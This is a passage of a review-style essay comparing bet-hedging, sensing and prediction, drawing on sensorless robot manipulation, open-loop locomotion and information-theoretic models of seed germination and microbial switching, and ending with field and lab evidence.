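Organisms can also add randomness to the response. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* distinguishes random switching, which ignores signals, from responsive switching, in which an organism senses a signal and responds only with a certain probability. According to one earlier model, responsive switching can outcompete random switching when signals usually precede a change but aren't reliable. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* reports something in between in yeast. In a medium with both glucose and maltose, cells of certain mutant strains differed widely in how strongly they expressed the genes for using maltose.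 They switched so slowly that new cells inherited their mother's state. (Whether a cue is worth following, and how much growth it can add, is a question for the next section.)

### Programs that need no sensing

Machines can work even without a cue. If a pendulum always starts in the same position and nothing disturbs it, the same sequence of motor commands will swing it upright every time. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) presents algorithms that learn such sequences by trial and error. The algorithms observe the pendulum's state during training, but the finished controller only plays back its list of commands. The list contains one action per time step, whereas a feedback policy must specify an action for every state the system might reach. But the controller can't react to anything unexpected.

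The pendulum's starting position is known, but a fixed program can also work when the starting position is unknown. Goldberg's paper on part orienting, described below, gives the example of a robot somewhere in an empty square room. If the robot drives north long enough to reach the wall from anywhere in the room, then west long enough to reach the next wall, it will end up in the northwest corner wherever it started, without using a sensor. Driving north narrows its possible positions to those along one wall, and driving west narrows them to the corner.

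Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, applied this idea to objects in a tray. They dropped a flat object into the tray at a random angle and tilted the tray in a planned series of directions, so that the object slid along the walls and into the corners. For some objects, a suitable series of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. *Nonprehensile Manipulation* (LaValle, 2020) describes an L-shaped Allen wrench that always ends up in the same position after a few tilts. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that used a simple model of sliding to find such programs, and ran the programs on an industrial robot arm. They summarized the results as "sometimes the programs work". They observed that the mechanics replace sensing, because an object in one position hits a wall and turns, while an object in another slides past.

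### Squeezing a part into place

In *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (1993), Goldberg proved a much more general result for a gripper with two parallel jaws. Each squeeze involves setting the gripper at an angle, closing the jaws as far as they will go, and opening them again.

A flat rectangular part, 3 units long and 2 wide, lies at an unknown angle between frictionless jaws. If θ is the angle between the part's long axis and the jaws, the gap between the jaws when they just touch the part is 3 sin θ + 2 cos θ, for θ between 0 and 90 degrees. This gap is widest at about 56 degrees. As the jaws close, the part turns whichever way lets the gap shrink, so a part that starts below that angle turns until its long sides lie flat against the jaws, and one that starts above it turns until its short sides do. The same happens in mirror image when the part leans the other way.

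After one squeeze, the long axis is either parallel to the jaws or at right angles to them. The gripper then rotates 45 degrees and squeezes again. The long axis starts this second squeeze 45 degrees to one side of the jaws or the other. Either way, the angle is below 56 degrees, so the part ends with its long sides against the jaws. Two squeezes therefore bring the part to the same final alignment from any starting angle, and the second would still work if the part were misaligned by up to 11 degrees.

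For parts with more sides, let s(θ) be the final angle of a part squeezed from starting angle θ, with both angles measured relative to the jaws. The graph of s is a staircase because a range of starting angles leads to each final angle. Goldberg's algorithm builds the plan backward, starting with the widest step, which is the largest range of angles that a single squeeze brings to one angle. Then it looks for a wider range that a squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the first. Rotating the gripper lines the two up, so the next squeeze brings the part to a single angle. The algorithm repeats this with wider and wider ranges until it has covered every orientation that the gripper can distinguish.

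Goldberg proved that this search always succeeds. Let *T* be the smallest rotation after which the part responds to the gripper in the same way, so that s(θ + T) = s(θ) + T. A squeeze changes the width of a range from *h* to s(θ + h) − s(θ). Averaged over all starting angles, the new width is still *h*, because the staircase rises by *T* over every interval of length *T*. Some range must therefore shrink unless every range of width *h* keeps its width, which happens only when *h* is a period of symmetry. At that point the plan is complete.

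The result holds only up to symmetry. A gripper is the same after half a turn, so two parts that start 180 degrees apart stay that far apart after any number of squeezes. Letting one jaw push the part before the other closes removes this ambiguity, unless the part itself is symmetrical. Chen and Ierardi (1995) later showed in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts* that a part with *n* sides never needs more than 2n − 1 steps, and that this bound can't be improved.

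These plans can bring a part to a correct result from every starting angle, without sacrificing some cases to save others as a seed bank does. This is possible because all the cases obey the same mechanics and differ only in where the part starts. A part with a different outline may need different angles, so the planner needs the outline, although the gripper doesn't. Goldberg also assumed that parts are flat and rigid and arrive one at a time. When he tested plans with the pushing step on real robots, almost all trials succeeded. Occasionally a part failed to settle against the pushing jaw, perhaps because the push was too short or the estimate of the part's center of mass was wrong.

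### Varying the object

A fixed program can sometimes also tolerate different objects. Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022), in *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, programmed a soft, air-filled robot hand to give a cube a quarter turn and shift it back to its starting place. They watched the cube while adjusting the air in each finger with sliders, recorded 13 settings, and played them back without sensing the cube. They had expected the playback to fail, but after some tuning the hand spun a Rubik's cube 140 times before it slipped out.

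Bhatt and colleagues designed the recording with only two cubes, but the same recording worked on seven objects, including a cylinder, and at speeds that differed by a factor of 80. Motion capture showed that it worked because the fingers acted as moving walls. In 33 successful trials, they pushed the cube from widely scattered starting positions into a narrow range, much as Goldberg's jaws do. The fingers were also soft, which accommodated differences in shape. The recording failed with pyramids, spheres, and objects that were too large for the fingers to close around, too small for the thumb to reach, or heavy enough to bend the fingers.

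*Caging in Time* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to pushing and catching. The planner tracks every state the object might be in and chooses movements that keep all of them inside an imaginary moving cage. A single bar can act as the cage by moving to whichever side needs a wall next. The robot pushed objects along the letters of "RICE" without sensing them, even when people swapped one unknown object for another partway through. It was about as accurate as a feedback controller, and errors in perception couldn't affect it. But the planning relies on a model of how far the object could move, and Wang and colleagues didn't address errors in the robot's own movements.

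### Walking without feeling the ground

Walking looks like a harder case, since a robot that loses its balance has to react. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, nonetheless made simulated robots walk with simple oscillators. The desired angle of each joint rises and falls as a sine wave,

a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where *a* is the size of the swing, *b* its midpoint, φ the joint's offset from the others, and θ(t) a clock that can run at different speeds while the leg swings and while it supports the body. An optimizer tuned about a dozen such numbers per robot by trying out gaits and scoring them.

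The table compares the average scores of the oscillators with those of policies that use sensors (higher is better). Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and augmented random search (ARS) trains much simpler policies.

| Simulated robot | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training | ARS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 4,514 |
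| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 3,192 |

With equal training, SAC scored two to four times as high as the oscillators on four of the five robots, so sensing clearly helped. But the oscillators made all five robots move, and they outscored SAC on the swimmer. Sensor noise or faults quickly degraded SAC's performance but didn't affect the oscillators. Random pushes did degrade the oscillators' performance, and they cannot recover from a fall.

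Raffin and colleagues also moved both controllers from simulation to a real four-legged robot without any special preparation. With SAC, walking speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 meters per second because SAC had learned jerky commands that the real motors couldn't follow. With the oscillators, it fell from 0.55 to 0.36 meters per second, which was still the fastest walk on record for that robot.

These robots follow an open-loop gait but use feedback to control their joints. A small controller compares each joint's actual angle with the desired one and corrects the difference. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real motors usually come with one.

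Later designs have often kept the oscillator and added sensing. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (2026) describes a robot in which an open-loop oscillator supplies the basic steps and a learned policy adds small corrections for balance and steering. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reviews other combinations, including policies that adjust the speed and size of the oscillations. One system it describes, AllGaits, can switch between nine gaits, and a real robot has performed some that were absent from its training.

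An oscillator can also emerge without anyone building it in. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, trained policies for a $300 robot whose motors respond 76 milliseconds late. This delay makes feedback work poorly, because the readings are out of date by the time the motors act on them. A network with memory learned to produce its own walking rhythm. When they delayed the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds, this rhythm persisted, while that of a memoryless network collapsed.

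On the real robot, only 6 of the network's 60 inputs came from sensors, which measured rotation and tilt. Weddington and colleagues call this open-loop operation because the robot doesn't use its actual joint readings, but a second network replaces those readings with predictions of where each joint will be after a given command. The robot can walk with little sensing partly because it has a model of its own motors, so a robot that uses few sensors may still rely on a model.

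### Training over randomized physics

Engineers often train a robot's policy in simulations whose friction, masses and motor strengths vary from run to run, hoping that the real robot's values will fall within the simulated range. The policy must then succeed in many settings. Whether it has to identify the setting it is in depends on the task and on whether it has memory.

Suppose an arm has to reach a mark, and its motor is either weak, moving the arm half as far as commanded, or strong, moving it one and a half times as far. A memoryless policy uses only the remaining distance. If it always commands a movement of that distance, the weak motor stops halfway and the strong one overshoots by half the distance. Either way, the error halves with every move, and after five moves it is about 3 percent of the original distance. Commanding any other fixed proportion of the remaining distance would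 make the error shrink more slowly with one of the two motors. This policy resembles the single safe type of a conservative bet-hedger.

A policy with memory can start with the same command, compare it with how far the arm moved, and work out the motor's strength. Its second move then puts the arm exactly on the mark. If the arm only has to reach the mark eventually, both policies succeed with both motors, so we can't tell from success which kind of policy the arm is using. If the task allows only two moves, the memoryless policy fails.

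The policies differ more when tested on motors outside the training range. If a motor moves the arm two and a half times as far as commanded, the memoryless policy's error grows by half with each move. A policy that calculates the motor's strength from its first move still reaches the mark on its second. But a policy that only learned to distinguish the two training motors would miss, even though it also has memory and performed perfectly in training.

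OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) found a similar difference in a robot hand trained with randomized physics. Policies with memory turned a real block more times in a row than memoryless ones. The researchers could often predict from the memory's contents whether a simulated block was larger or smaller than average, which suggests that the policy was identifying its setting as it went along. Memory doesn't always serve that purpose. Weddington and colleagues also varied the motor delay during training, but they found a rhythm in their network's memory.

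## When sensing and prediction do better than hedging

In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann define a cue's value as the largest loss in long-term growth rate at which natural selection would still favor the ability to detect it. The value is therefore the best growth rate a lineage can reach using the cue, minus the best it can reach without it.

### Uncertainty as lost growth

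Bergstrom and Lachmann give an example with ten equally common environments, where each organism survives only if its type matches the environment. Without a cue, the lineage does best to produce all ten types in equal numbers, and a tenth of its members survive each generation. If a cue rules out five of the environments, the lineage can produce only the other five types, again in equal numbers, and a fifth survive, twice as many as without the cue.

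Entropy extends this way of counting to environments that aren't equally common. If environment *i* has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of the environment is zero if only one environment can occur and highest if all are equally common. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and halving a set of equally likely possibilities reduces the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

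In Kelly's case, where only the right type survives, a lineage that hedges in the best proportions grows at Σ pᵢ ln mᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where mᵢ is the factor by which the right type multiplies in environment i. A lineage that knew each environment in advance would produce only the right type and grow at Σ pᵢ ln mᵢ. The difference between the two rates is the entropy of the environment, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, whatever the values of mᵢ.

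Hedging in the wrong proportions slows growth further, though often not by much. When two environments occur 60 and 40 percent of the time, a lineage that splits itself 60 to 40 loses 0.673 nats of growth per generation, the entropy of the environment, compared with one that knows which environment is coming. A lineage that splits itself evenly loses only another 0.020 nats, or about 2 percent a generation. In this case, knowing which environment is coming matters far more than knowing exactly how often each one occurs.

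Most cues only make some environments more likely than others. The lineage then does best to hedge in proportion to the probabilities given the cue, and its growth rate falls short of the rate with full information by the average entropy that remains after the cue. In this simplest case, a cue that the whole lineage shares raises its growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which is the average reduction in entropy.

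Rivoire and Leibler trace these equalities to three assumptions: individuals inherit no information from their parents, they all receive the same cue, and only the right type survives. Dropping any of them changes the value of a cue.

### What a forecast is worth to a seed

In the earlier seed example (six good years in ten, a yield of ten seeds, 80 percent survival for dormant seeds), the blind lineage grows by about 0.653 nats a year. With a perfect forecast, every seed would germinate in good years and stay dormant in bad ones, so the lineage would grow by

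0.6 × ln 10 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 1.292

nats a year. That is a yearly factor of 3.64 instead of 1.92. The gain is about 0.64 nats, slightly less than the entropy of 0.673, because dormant seeds also survive good years and the blind lineage benefits from this.

Now suppose the forecast is right 90 percent of the time in both kinds of year. It predicts a good year 58 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and 93.1 percent of those predictions are correct. After a prediction of a bad year, the chance of a good one is 14.3 percent. Cohen's formula, with each of these probabilities in place of *p*, gives the best germination fractions:

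| Forecast | Actual year | Share of years | Fraction germinating | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.54 | 0.925 | 9.31 |
| Good | Bad | 0.04 | 0.925 | 0.060 |
| Bad | Good | 0.06 | 0.068 | 1.43 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.36 | 0.068 | 0.745 |

Multiplying each share by the logarithm of its factor and adding the results gives a growth rate of about 1.008 nats, a gain of 0.355. The mutual information is also 0.355 nats, because the forecast reduces the average uncertainty from 0.673 nats to 0.318.

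A plant has to pay for this forecast, for example by building and running sensors. If the cost reduces its multiplication factor by the same proportion every year, sensing pays only if the plant keeps at least e^−0.355, or about 70 percent, of the factor it would otherwise have. A plant that gave up more than about 30 percent would lose to a blind hedger. Less accurate forecasts justify much smaller costs:

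| Forecast accuracy | Mutual information (nats) | Gain in growth (nats) | Largest worthwhile cut in the yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.019 | 0.019 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.079 | 0.079 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.186 | 0.186 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.355 | 0.355 | 30% |
| 100% | 0.673 | 0.640 | 47% |

These gains assume the best possible response to the forecast. A lineage can rely too heavily on a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. If it germinates 99 percent of its seeds when the forecast is good and 1 percent when it is bad, it multiplies by 1.87 a year, which is less than the blind hedger's 1.92 and the 2.31 that the best response would achieve.

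In *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate*, Pugatch, Barkai and Tlusty (2013) divide the growth rate into three parts in a way that shows such waste. The first is the rate that a blind lineage can guarantee under any mixture of environments. The second is a bonus when the actual mixture is better than the worst one. The third is the information the lineage receives minus the information it fails to use. For the seeds, the guaranteed rate is that of complete dormancy, ln 0.8 or −0.223 nats, and the bonus is 0.876, which add up to the blind hedger's growth rate of 0.653. The overconfident lineage wastes more information than its forecast provides, so its third part is negative.

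### When a cue is worth less than its information

In a later paper, also called *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) explain what happens when the wrong type can survive. They describe each real type as a mixture of imaginary extreme types, each of which survives in only one environment. A germinating seed is itself an extreme type, since it leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed leaves 0.8 seeds in either kind of year. A mixture would leave the same number if 8 percent of it were the germinating type and 92 percent were a type that leaves 0.87 seeds in bad years and none in good ones. Keeping a seed dormant is therefore, in effect, still an 8 percent bet on a good year.

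This accounts for the best blind fraction of 0.565. Counting each dormant seed as an 8 percent bet on a good year, the lineage places a total of 0.565 + 0.08 × 0.435, or 0.6, on a good year, which matches the probability of one. But it can never place less than 8 percent on a good year, even with a forecast of a bad one. This limit reduces the value of a perfect forecast by ln(1/0.92), or 0.083 nats, in each bad year, which averages 0.033 nats over all years. Subtracting that average from the entropy of 0.673 nats gives the forecast's value of 0.640 nats.

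A shared cue increases a lineage's growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the cue and the environment, provided the lineage can match its bets to the odds both with and without the cue. For the seeds, this holds until the forecast is right about 94.5 percent of the time. With a more accurate forecast, the chance of a good year after a forecast of a bad year is below 8 percent. No seed should germinate after such a forecast, and the gain in growth rate is smaller than the mutual information.

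A weak cue may not help a lineage that does best by producing only one type. Rivoire and Leibler worked out when hedging without a cue helps in the case of two types and two environments. If the right type outperforms the wrong one by the same ratio in both environments, hedging helps only when that ratio is greater than the odds in favor of the more common environment. In Dombry and colleagues' example, the ratio was 1.5 to 0.6, or 2.5, so hedging stopped helping once the first environment occurred more than about 71 percent of the time.

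Suppose that in the same example the first environment occurs 90 percent of the time and a shared cue is right three times in four. When the cue indicates the second environment, the first still has a probability of 75 percent, so the lineage should produce only the first type whatever the cue. The cue therefore adds nothing to growth, although it carries about 0.049 nats of information.

A shared cue can't raise the long-run growth rate by more than its mutual information with the environment, however well or badly the types perform. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove this for a perfect cue by comparing an informed lineage with one that lacks the cue. Each seed in the uninformed lineage gets a random forecast, which is "good year" 60 percent of the time, and develops as an informed seed would under that forecast. In a good year, at least 60 percent of these seeds develop as informed seeds do,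 so the lineage multiplies by at least 0.6 times the informed lineage's factor. In a bad year it multiplies by at least 0.4 times that factor. The average loss in log growth is therefore at most 0.673 nats, the entropy of the environment.

This is only an upper limit, because mutual information doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that knowing when the sun rises on Mars is as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth. Measuring how much an organism can sense therefore gives only the most it could gain, which may be far more than its actual gain.

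### Cues that individuals sense separately

The upper limit also depends on everyone receiving the same cue. Suppose two environments are equally common, the wrong type dies, and a cue is right 80 percent of the time, which gives it 0.193 nats of mutual information with the environment. If the whole lineage shares the cue, it has to hedge in case the cue is wrong. It does best by making 80 percent of its members the type the cue favors, which adds exactly 0.193 nats.

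If each individual instead gets its own reading and follows it, 80 percent of the lineage has the right type in every generation, compared with 50 percent without a cue. Growth rises by ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.470 nats, which is more than twice the information in a single reading.

Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2018), in *Individual Sensing can Gain more Fitness than its Information*, proved a general version of this result. If separate and shared readings are equally accurate and individuals respond to them by the same rule, separate readings give at least as much growth on average. The extra growth comes from selection. Individuals that happen to get a correct reading leave more offspring, so the survivors' ancestors got correct readings more often than the sensor usually gives them.

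A shared cue can still do better than separate readings in a particular generation. In Kobayashi and Sughiyama's simulation, cells detect which of two nutrients is plentiful with 80 percent accuracy and adopt the corresponding type 95 percent of the time. A cell of the right type multiplies by 2.24 and one of the wrong type by 0.32. When each cell takes its own reading, 77 percent of the cells have the right type, and the population multiplies by about 1.80. When all the cells share one reading, the population multiplies by 2.14 if the reading is right and by 0.42 if it is wrong. The shared reading does better in four generations out of five, but over the long run the population multiplies by only about 1.54 per generation.

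Rivoire and Leibler found that individuals don't need to calculate probabilities to get this benefit. In one of their examples, one environment occurs 10 percent of the time, and each individual gets its own reading of the environment. If fewer than 10 percent of readings are wrong, individuals do best by treating every reading as correct. With more errors, they should hedge when their reading indicates the rare environment. A lineage that shared one reading and trusted it completely would die out the first time that reading was wrong.

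### Paying for information

It seems that free information should never do harm. Field and Bonsall (2017) present McNamara and Dall's proof of this in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*. An organism that makes an observation can still do whatever it would have done without it. Its revised beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its original ones, so keeping to the old action has the same expected value as before. Choosing the best action after each observation does at least as well.

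Field and Bonsall reply that collecting information takes energy and time. They point out that an observation sometimes can't improve the organism's choice, so any energy or time spent on it leaves the organism worse off. This happens when only one action leads to any reproduction, when only one observation can occur, or when the organism can't respond to the cues. They suggest this could help explain sleep, since an animal that is safe for a while gains nothing by staying alert. Even when information improves choices, the loss from collecting it can outweigh the benefit. For example, a plant that gave up 10 percent of its yearly multiplication for a 70 percent forecast would be better off without the forecast.

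They also argue, less convincingly, that even free information may not benefit an animal that follows rules of thumb derived from typical experience, because a typical observation may leave its expected fitness lower than before. But the lower expectation may just reflect bad news. An animal that notices a predator has worse prospects than it thought, but it is still better off for having noticed.

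The proof also concerns an individual's expected reproduction, which can differ from what is best for the lineage. After a 90 percent forecast of a good year, a seed leaves 9.3 offspring on average if it germinates and 0.8 if it doesn't. But if every seed germinates, the lineage dies out the first time a forecast of a good year is wrong. To gain the full 0.355 nats, the lineage has to keep 7.5 percent of its seeds dormant even when a good year is forecast.

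### Slow responses and lasting conditions

Even perfect sensing is less useful if the environment changes before the organism has responded. In an example with two equally common environments, there is a 10 percent chance of a switch between them in each generation, and the wrong type dies. A lineage without memory that sensed the environment perfectly and responded at once would gain 0.693 nats. The gain would fall to 0.368 nats if the response took one generation, 0.055 if it took five, and 0.006 if it took ten.

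Nemenman (2011), in *Information theory and adaptation*, argues that since every action takes time, information is useful only if it helps to predict conditions at the time of the action. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, modeled populations that need time to adjust their mixture of types. When the environment switched too fast for the populations to adjust, the mixture carried little information about the environment, and growth was only slightly better than if the mixture had been unrelated to it. They also found that each further gain in information added less growth.

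Conditions that last make memory useful, because the present environment helps to predict the next one. If the wrong type always dies, every survivor's type matches the environment it has just lived through. Offspring that usually copy their parent's type therefore use information about the past without sensing anything. (Lineages can also carry such a memory in other ways, which a later section describes.) Rivoire and Leibler show that in this case memory is worth the mutual information between one environment and the next. Sensing can then remove only the uncertainty that memory leaves:

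| Chance of a switch per generation | Value of memory (nats) | Most that sensing can add (nats) | Largest worthwhile cut in the growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.325 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.637 | 0.056 | 5% |

When the environment switches about once in a hundred generations, a lineage whose members switch type at random at the same rate does almost as well without sensors, so sensors that reduce each generation's growth factor by more than 5 percent aren't worth having. Memory also lowers the value of an imperfect cue. If the environment has a 10 percent chance of switching each generation, a shared cue that is right 90 percent of the time adds 0.368 nats to the growth rate of a lineage without memory but only 0.146 to that of a lineage with it.

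When conditions persist, tomorrow's cue also carries information about today's environment, but it arrives too late to use. Rivoire and Leibler therefore replace mutual information with directed information, which counts only the cues received so far.

The best strategy depends heavily on how fast the environment changes. If conditions last for many generations, few strategies do better than inheriting a type and occasionally switching at random. If conditions change often but a good cue arrives in time, sensing can be worthwhile even when it places a large burden on the organism. If conditions change before the organism can respond, the cue is out of date, and the lineage does best with a fixed mixture of types, or with a single type when being the wrong type does little harm.

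### What a model adds to a fixed response

A lineage can gain everything described so far with a fixed rule. With the 90 percent forecast, the best policy is to germinate a fraction 0.925 of seeds after a good forecast and 0.068 after a bad one. Calculating these fractions requires probabilities, but a lineage that inherited them would grow at least as fast as one that recalculated the odds every year. According to Field and Bonsall, biologists generally suspect that animals also use rules of thumb that approximate the best calculation.

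A fixed rule, such as the snowshoe hares' response to day length, requires the relation between cue and environment to stay the same. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* considers organisms that use a cue to time an activity. Their average loss of fitness is proportional to the part of the variation in the best time that the cue does not explain.

Suppose birds lay their eggs 20 days after the buds open, and the best date varies around that day with a standard deviation of 4 days. If warming shortens the best delay to 12 days, the average squared error rises from 16 to 80, even though bud opening predicts the best date as well as before. Natural selection or learning could eventually correct the rule, but a bird with a model of how warmth speeds up caterpillar growth could work out the new delay in the first warm spring.

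A model can also help when cues occur in new combinations. Twenty yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations, and selection can't tune a separate response to each one if most have never occurred. Sometimes a simple rule for adding up the evidence is enough. If two independent 80 percent forecasts both indicate a bad year, the odds of a good one fall from 1.5 to about 0.09, and only 0.6 percent of the seeds should germinate. But such a rule fails when the meaning of one cue depends on another, as when warmth predicts growth in wet soil and drought in dry soil. A model of how heat and water affect plants could predict growth even in combinations that no ancestor had encountered.

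Changing goals are more of a problem for machines than for plants, because a plant lineage succeeds or fails only by its growth. A gardener might want a drier bed for cacti, or want the bed moist by Sunday with as little water as possible. A controller with a soil probe can keep the bed drier if someone lowers its moisture target. To meet the Sunday goal, it has to compare watering schedules it may never have tried, which it can do with a model of how the soil drains.

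Prediction is also useful when actions have delayed effects. If the garden's water comes from a rainwater tank that has to last all summer, watering today leaves less for August. A fixed rule could use the date and the water level, and after enough summers of tuning it might do as well as a planner. If the owner installs a larger tank, the planner can work out a new schedule in the first summer, while the rule needs tuning again. How much the planner gains depends on how often such changes happen and how long the rule takes to catch up.

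## What has been observed in plants, microbes and animals

Biologists can calculate when a lineage should hedge, follow a cue or do both, but the calculation can't show that any real organism evolved its habits for that reason. In 2011 Andrew Simons, a biologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, reviewed more than a hundred studies of possible bet-hedging and sorted their evidence into six grades. In paraphrase, they are:

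1. An organism has a trait that could be a hedge.
2. The trait occurs where conditions are unpredictable.
3. Populations or species in less predictable conditions show more of it.
4. Natural selection on the trait fluctuates, favoring different values at different times.
5. Under those fluctuations, the trait raises long-term growth.
6. The amount of hedging matches the optimum calculated from the fluctuations.

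Most of the studies had only the weaker grades of evidence. Long-term growth can depend on a few disastrous years, so measuring it in nature takes decades of records. Lee (2025) notes in *Variable stressor exposure shapes fitness within and across generations* that experimental examples are also limited, because unpredictable conditions are difficult to produce.

### Decades of records from the desert

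The best evidence from nature comes from the winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert. Since 1982, researchers have returned to the same plots on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson after every autumn and winter rain. They map each new seedling, follow it until it dies and count the seeds it produces. Since the winter of 1989–90 they have also taken soil cores, usually in February, after germination ends and before the plants drop new seeds. The germination fraction for a year is N/(N + S), where *N* is the number of seedlings and *S* is the number of seeds still in the soil, both for the same area.

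In 2007 Lawrence Venable used 21 years of these records to compare species. Reproduction varied from year to year mainly because of rainfall, and some species were more sensitive to rain than others. The Desert Laboratory reports that the more sensitive species, whose success varied more, had lower germination fractions. This is evidence of the third grade, and the field records of good and bad years partly meet the standard for the fourth. But a correlation between species can't show whether any of them holds back the right number of seeds.

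Gremer and Venable took up that question in 2014, using models of the kind Cohen introduced. Models that included competition between seedlings predicted the real germination fractions better than models without it. In the version that Gremer and colleagues used two years later, the yield of a seedling is roughly

Y = K / (1 + aGn)

where *K* is the number of seeds it would produce without neighbors, *n* the number of seeds in the plot, *G* the fraction that germinates and *a* the strength of competition. Crowding makes dormancy less of a sacrifice. Suppose a seedling on its own would produce ten seeds and a dormant seed has an 80 percent chance of surviving the year. In an empty plot, a seed that stays dormant gives up 9.2 seeds on average. If 100 other seeds have germinated and *a* is 0.09, each seedling produces only one seed, so the dormant seed gives up 0.2.

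When plants crowd each other, the best germination fraction for one plant depends on what the others do. Gremer and colleagues therefore looked for a fraction that no rare alternative could beat. They simulated a population with one fraction, added a few mutants with another, and followed both for 1,500 simulated years, each drawn at random from the field record. If the mutants grew faster over the long term, their fraction became the new standard, and the process was repeated until no mutant could succeed. The resulting fractions correlated with those in the field, as described earlier. This correlation is evidence of the sixth grade, which few other studies provide.

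They also examined when seeds germinated within each winter. Seeds come up in batches, each within days of a rain, and the batches can be weeks or months apart. Early seedlings have longer to grow and get water first, but they can die in a dry spell that later seedlings miss. Spreading germination over several batches is therefore another possible hedge. The review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* notes that variation within a season and variation between years probably often occur together. In the model, hedging helped on both timescales, and the calculated strategies matched the observed ones well.

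### The same average with and without a cue

A close match with the calculated average doesn't rule out the use of cues. In the earlier seed example, the best fraction without a forecast is 56.5 percent every year. With a forecast that is 90 percent accurate, the best fraction is 92.5 percent when the forecast is for a good year and 6.8 percent when it is for a bad one. A good year is forecast 58 percent of the time, so the long-term average is 0.58 × 0.925 + 0.42 × 0.068, which is also 56.5 percent.

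In Cohen's model, the best fraction of seeds to germinate rises linearly with the probability of a good year. Its average over all forecasts therefore equals the best fraction for the average probability, unless some forecasts are so reliable that the best response is to germinate every seed or none. A biologist who knew only the average fraction couldn't tell a lineage that hedges without a cue from one that follows a fairly good cue.

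The fraction of seeds that germinate varies from year to year, and Gremer and colleagues ran another set of simulations to compare this variation with a constant strategy. One simulated strategy germinated the same fraction every year, set at the species' long-term average. The other used the fractions recorded in the field, each paired with the same year's yields. The variable strategy did substantially better, which suggests that the real plants were responding to something that partly predicted the season. They were probably not responding to the previous year's weather, since earlier work on these plants had found no sign that good years follow good years. Gremer and colleagues conclude that the plants combine imperfect prediction with hedging.

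The evidence that individual plants hedge is weaker, because the field data give germination fractions for whole populations, which could in principle be genetic mixtures of plants that don't hedge. Gremer and colleagues mention unpublished observations that the seeds of individual plants do vary in when they germinate.

### Bacteria and yeast

Microbes make some of these problems easier. A single cell can found a population of near-identical descendants, and many generations fit into a week.

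Persister cells, which survived ampicillin in the experiment described earlier, are very rare in ordinary *E. coli*, so Balaban and colleagues (2004) used mutants that produce many more. In one mutant, persisters formed when the culture ran out of food and stopped growing, and some cells were then slow to resume growing in fresh medium. In another, cells became persisters spontaneously while the culture was growing. Only the second mutant fits the idea of switching without any signal. In the first, a change in the surroundings triggers dormancy, and chance affects which cells stay dormant for long.

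The experiment is good evidence that a hedging trait exists and can save a population from one catastrophe. It didn't measure growth over a long series of exposures or compare the number of persisters with how often bacteria encounter antibiotics in nature, so on Simons's scale it identifies a strong candidate.

Beaumont and colleagues (2009) instead observed hedging evolve. They grew 12 populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in shaken and still tubes, and after each round they kept only cells whose colonies looked different from those of the previous round. At first, each change in colony type came from a new mutation. But in two of the populations, a genotype evolved whose cells switched rapidly and at random between two colony types, so the population already contained one type when the experimenters rejected the other. A single mutation was enough to start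 the rapid switching, but it was advantageous only because of earlier mutations.

This experiment shows directly that selection can produce a hedging strategy because of its benefit over many rounds. That is roughly the fifth grade of evidence, though in an artificial environment. The selection regime was also extreme. It eliminated the most common type in every round, so a single type that did tolerably well throughout could not persist. Even so, ten of the 12 populations didn't evolve the switch.

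Acar and colleagues (2008) engineered a hedging strategy in yeast by making cells switch a gene on and off at random. The gene let the cells make uracil, an ingredient of RNA. Cells with the gene on grew faster in a medium without uracil, while cells with it off did better in a medium that contained uracil and a chemical that the gene's product turns into a poison.

Experimenters made one yeast strain that switched quickly between types and another that switched slowly, then compared their growth in a medium that changed back and forth. The fast switchers grew more when the medium changed often, and the slow switchers grew more when it changed rarely. This agrees with the theoretical result that switching rates should follow the rate at which the environment changes, although comparing two strains can't locate the exact optimum. The experiment also doesn't show why wild yeast varies, because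 the experimenters designed both the types and the environments.

### Flies that prefer sun or shade

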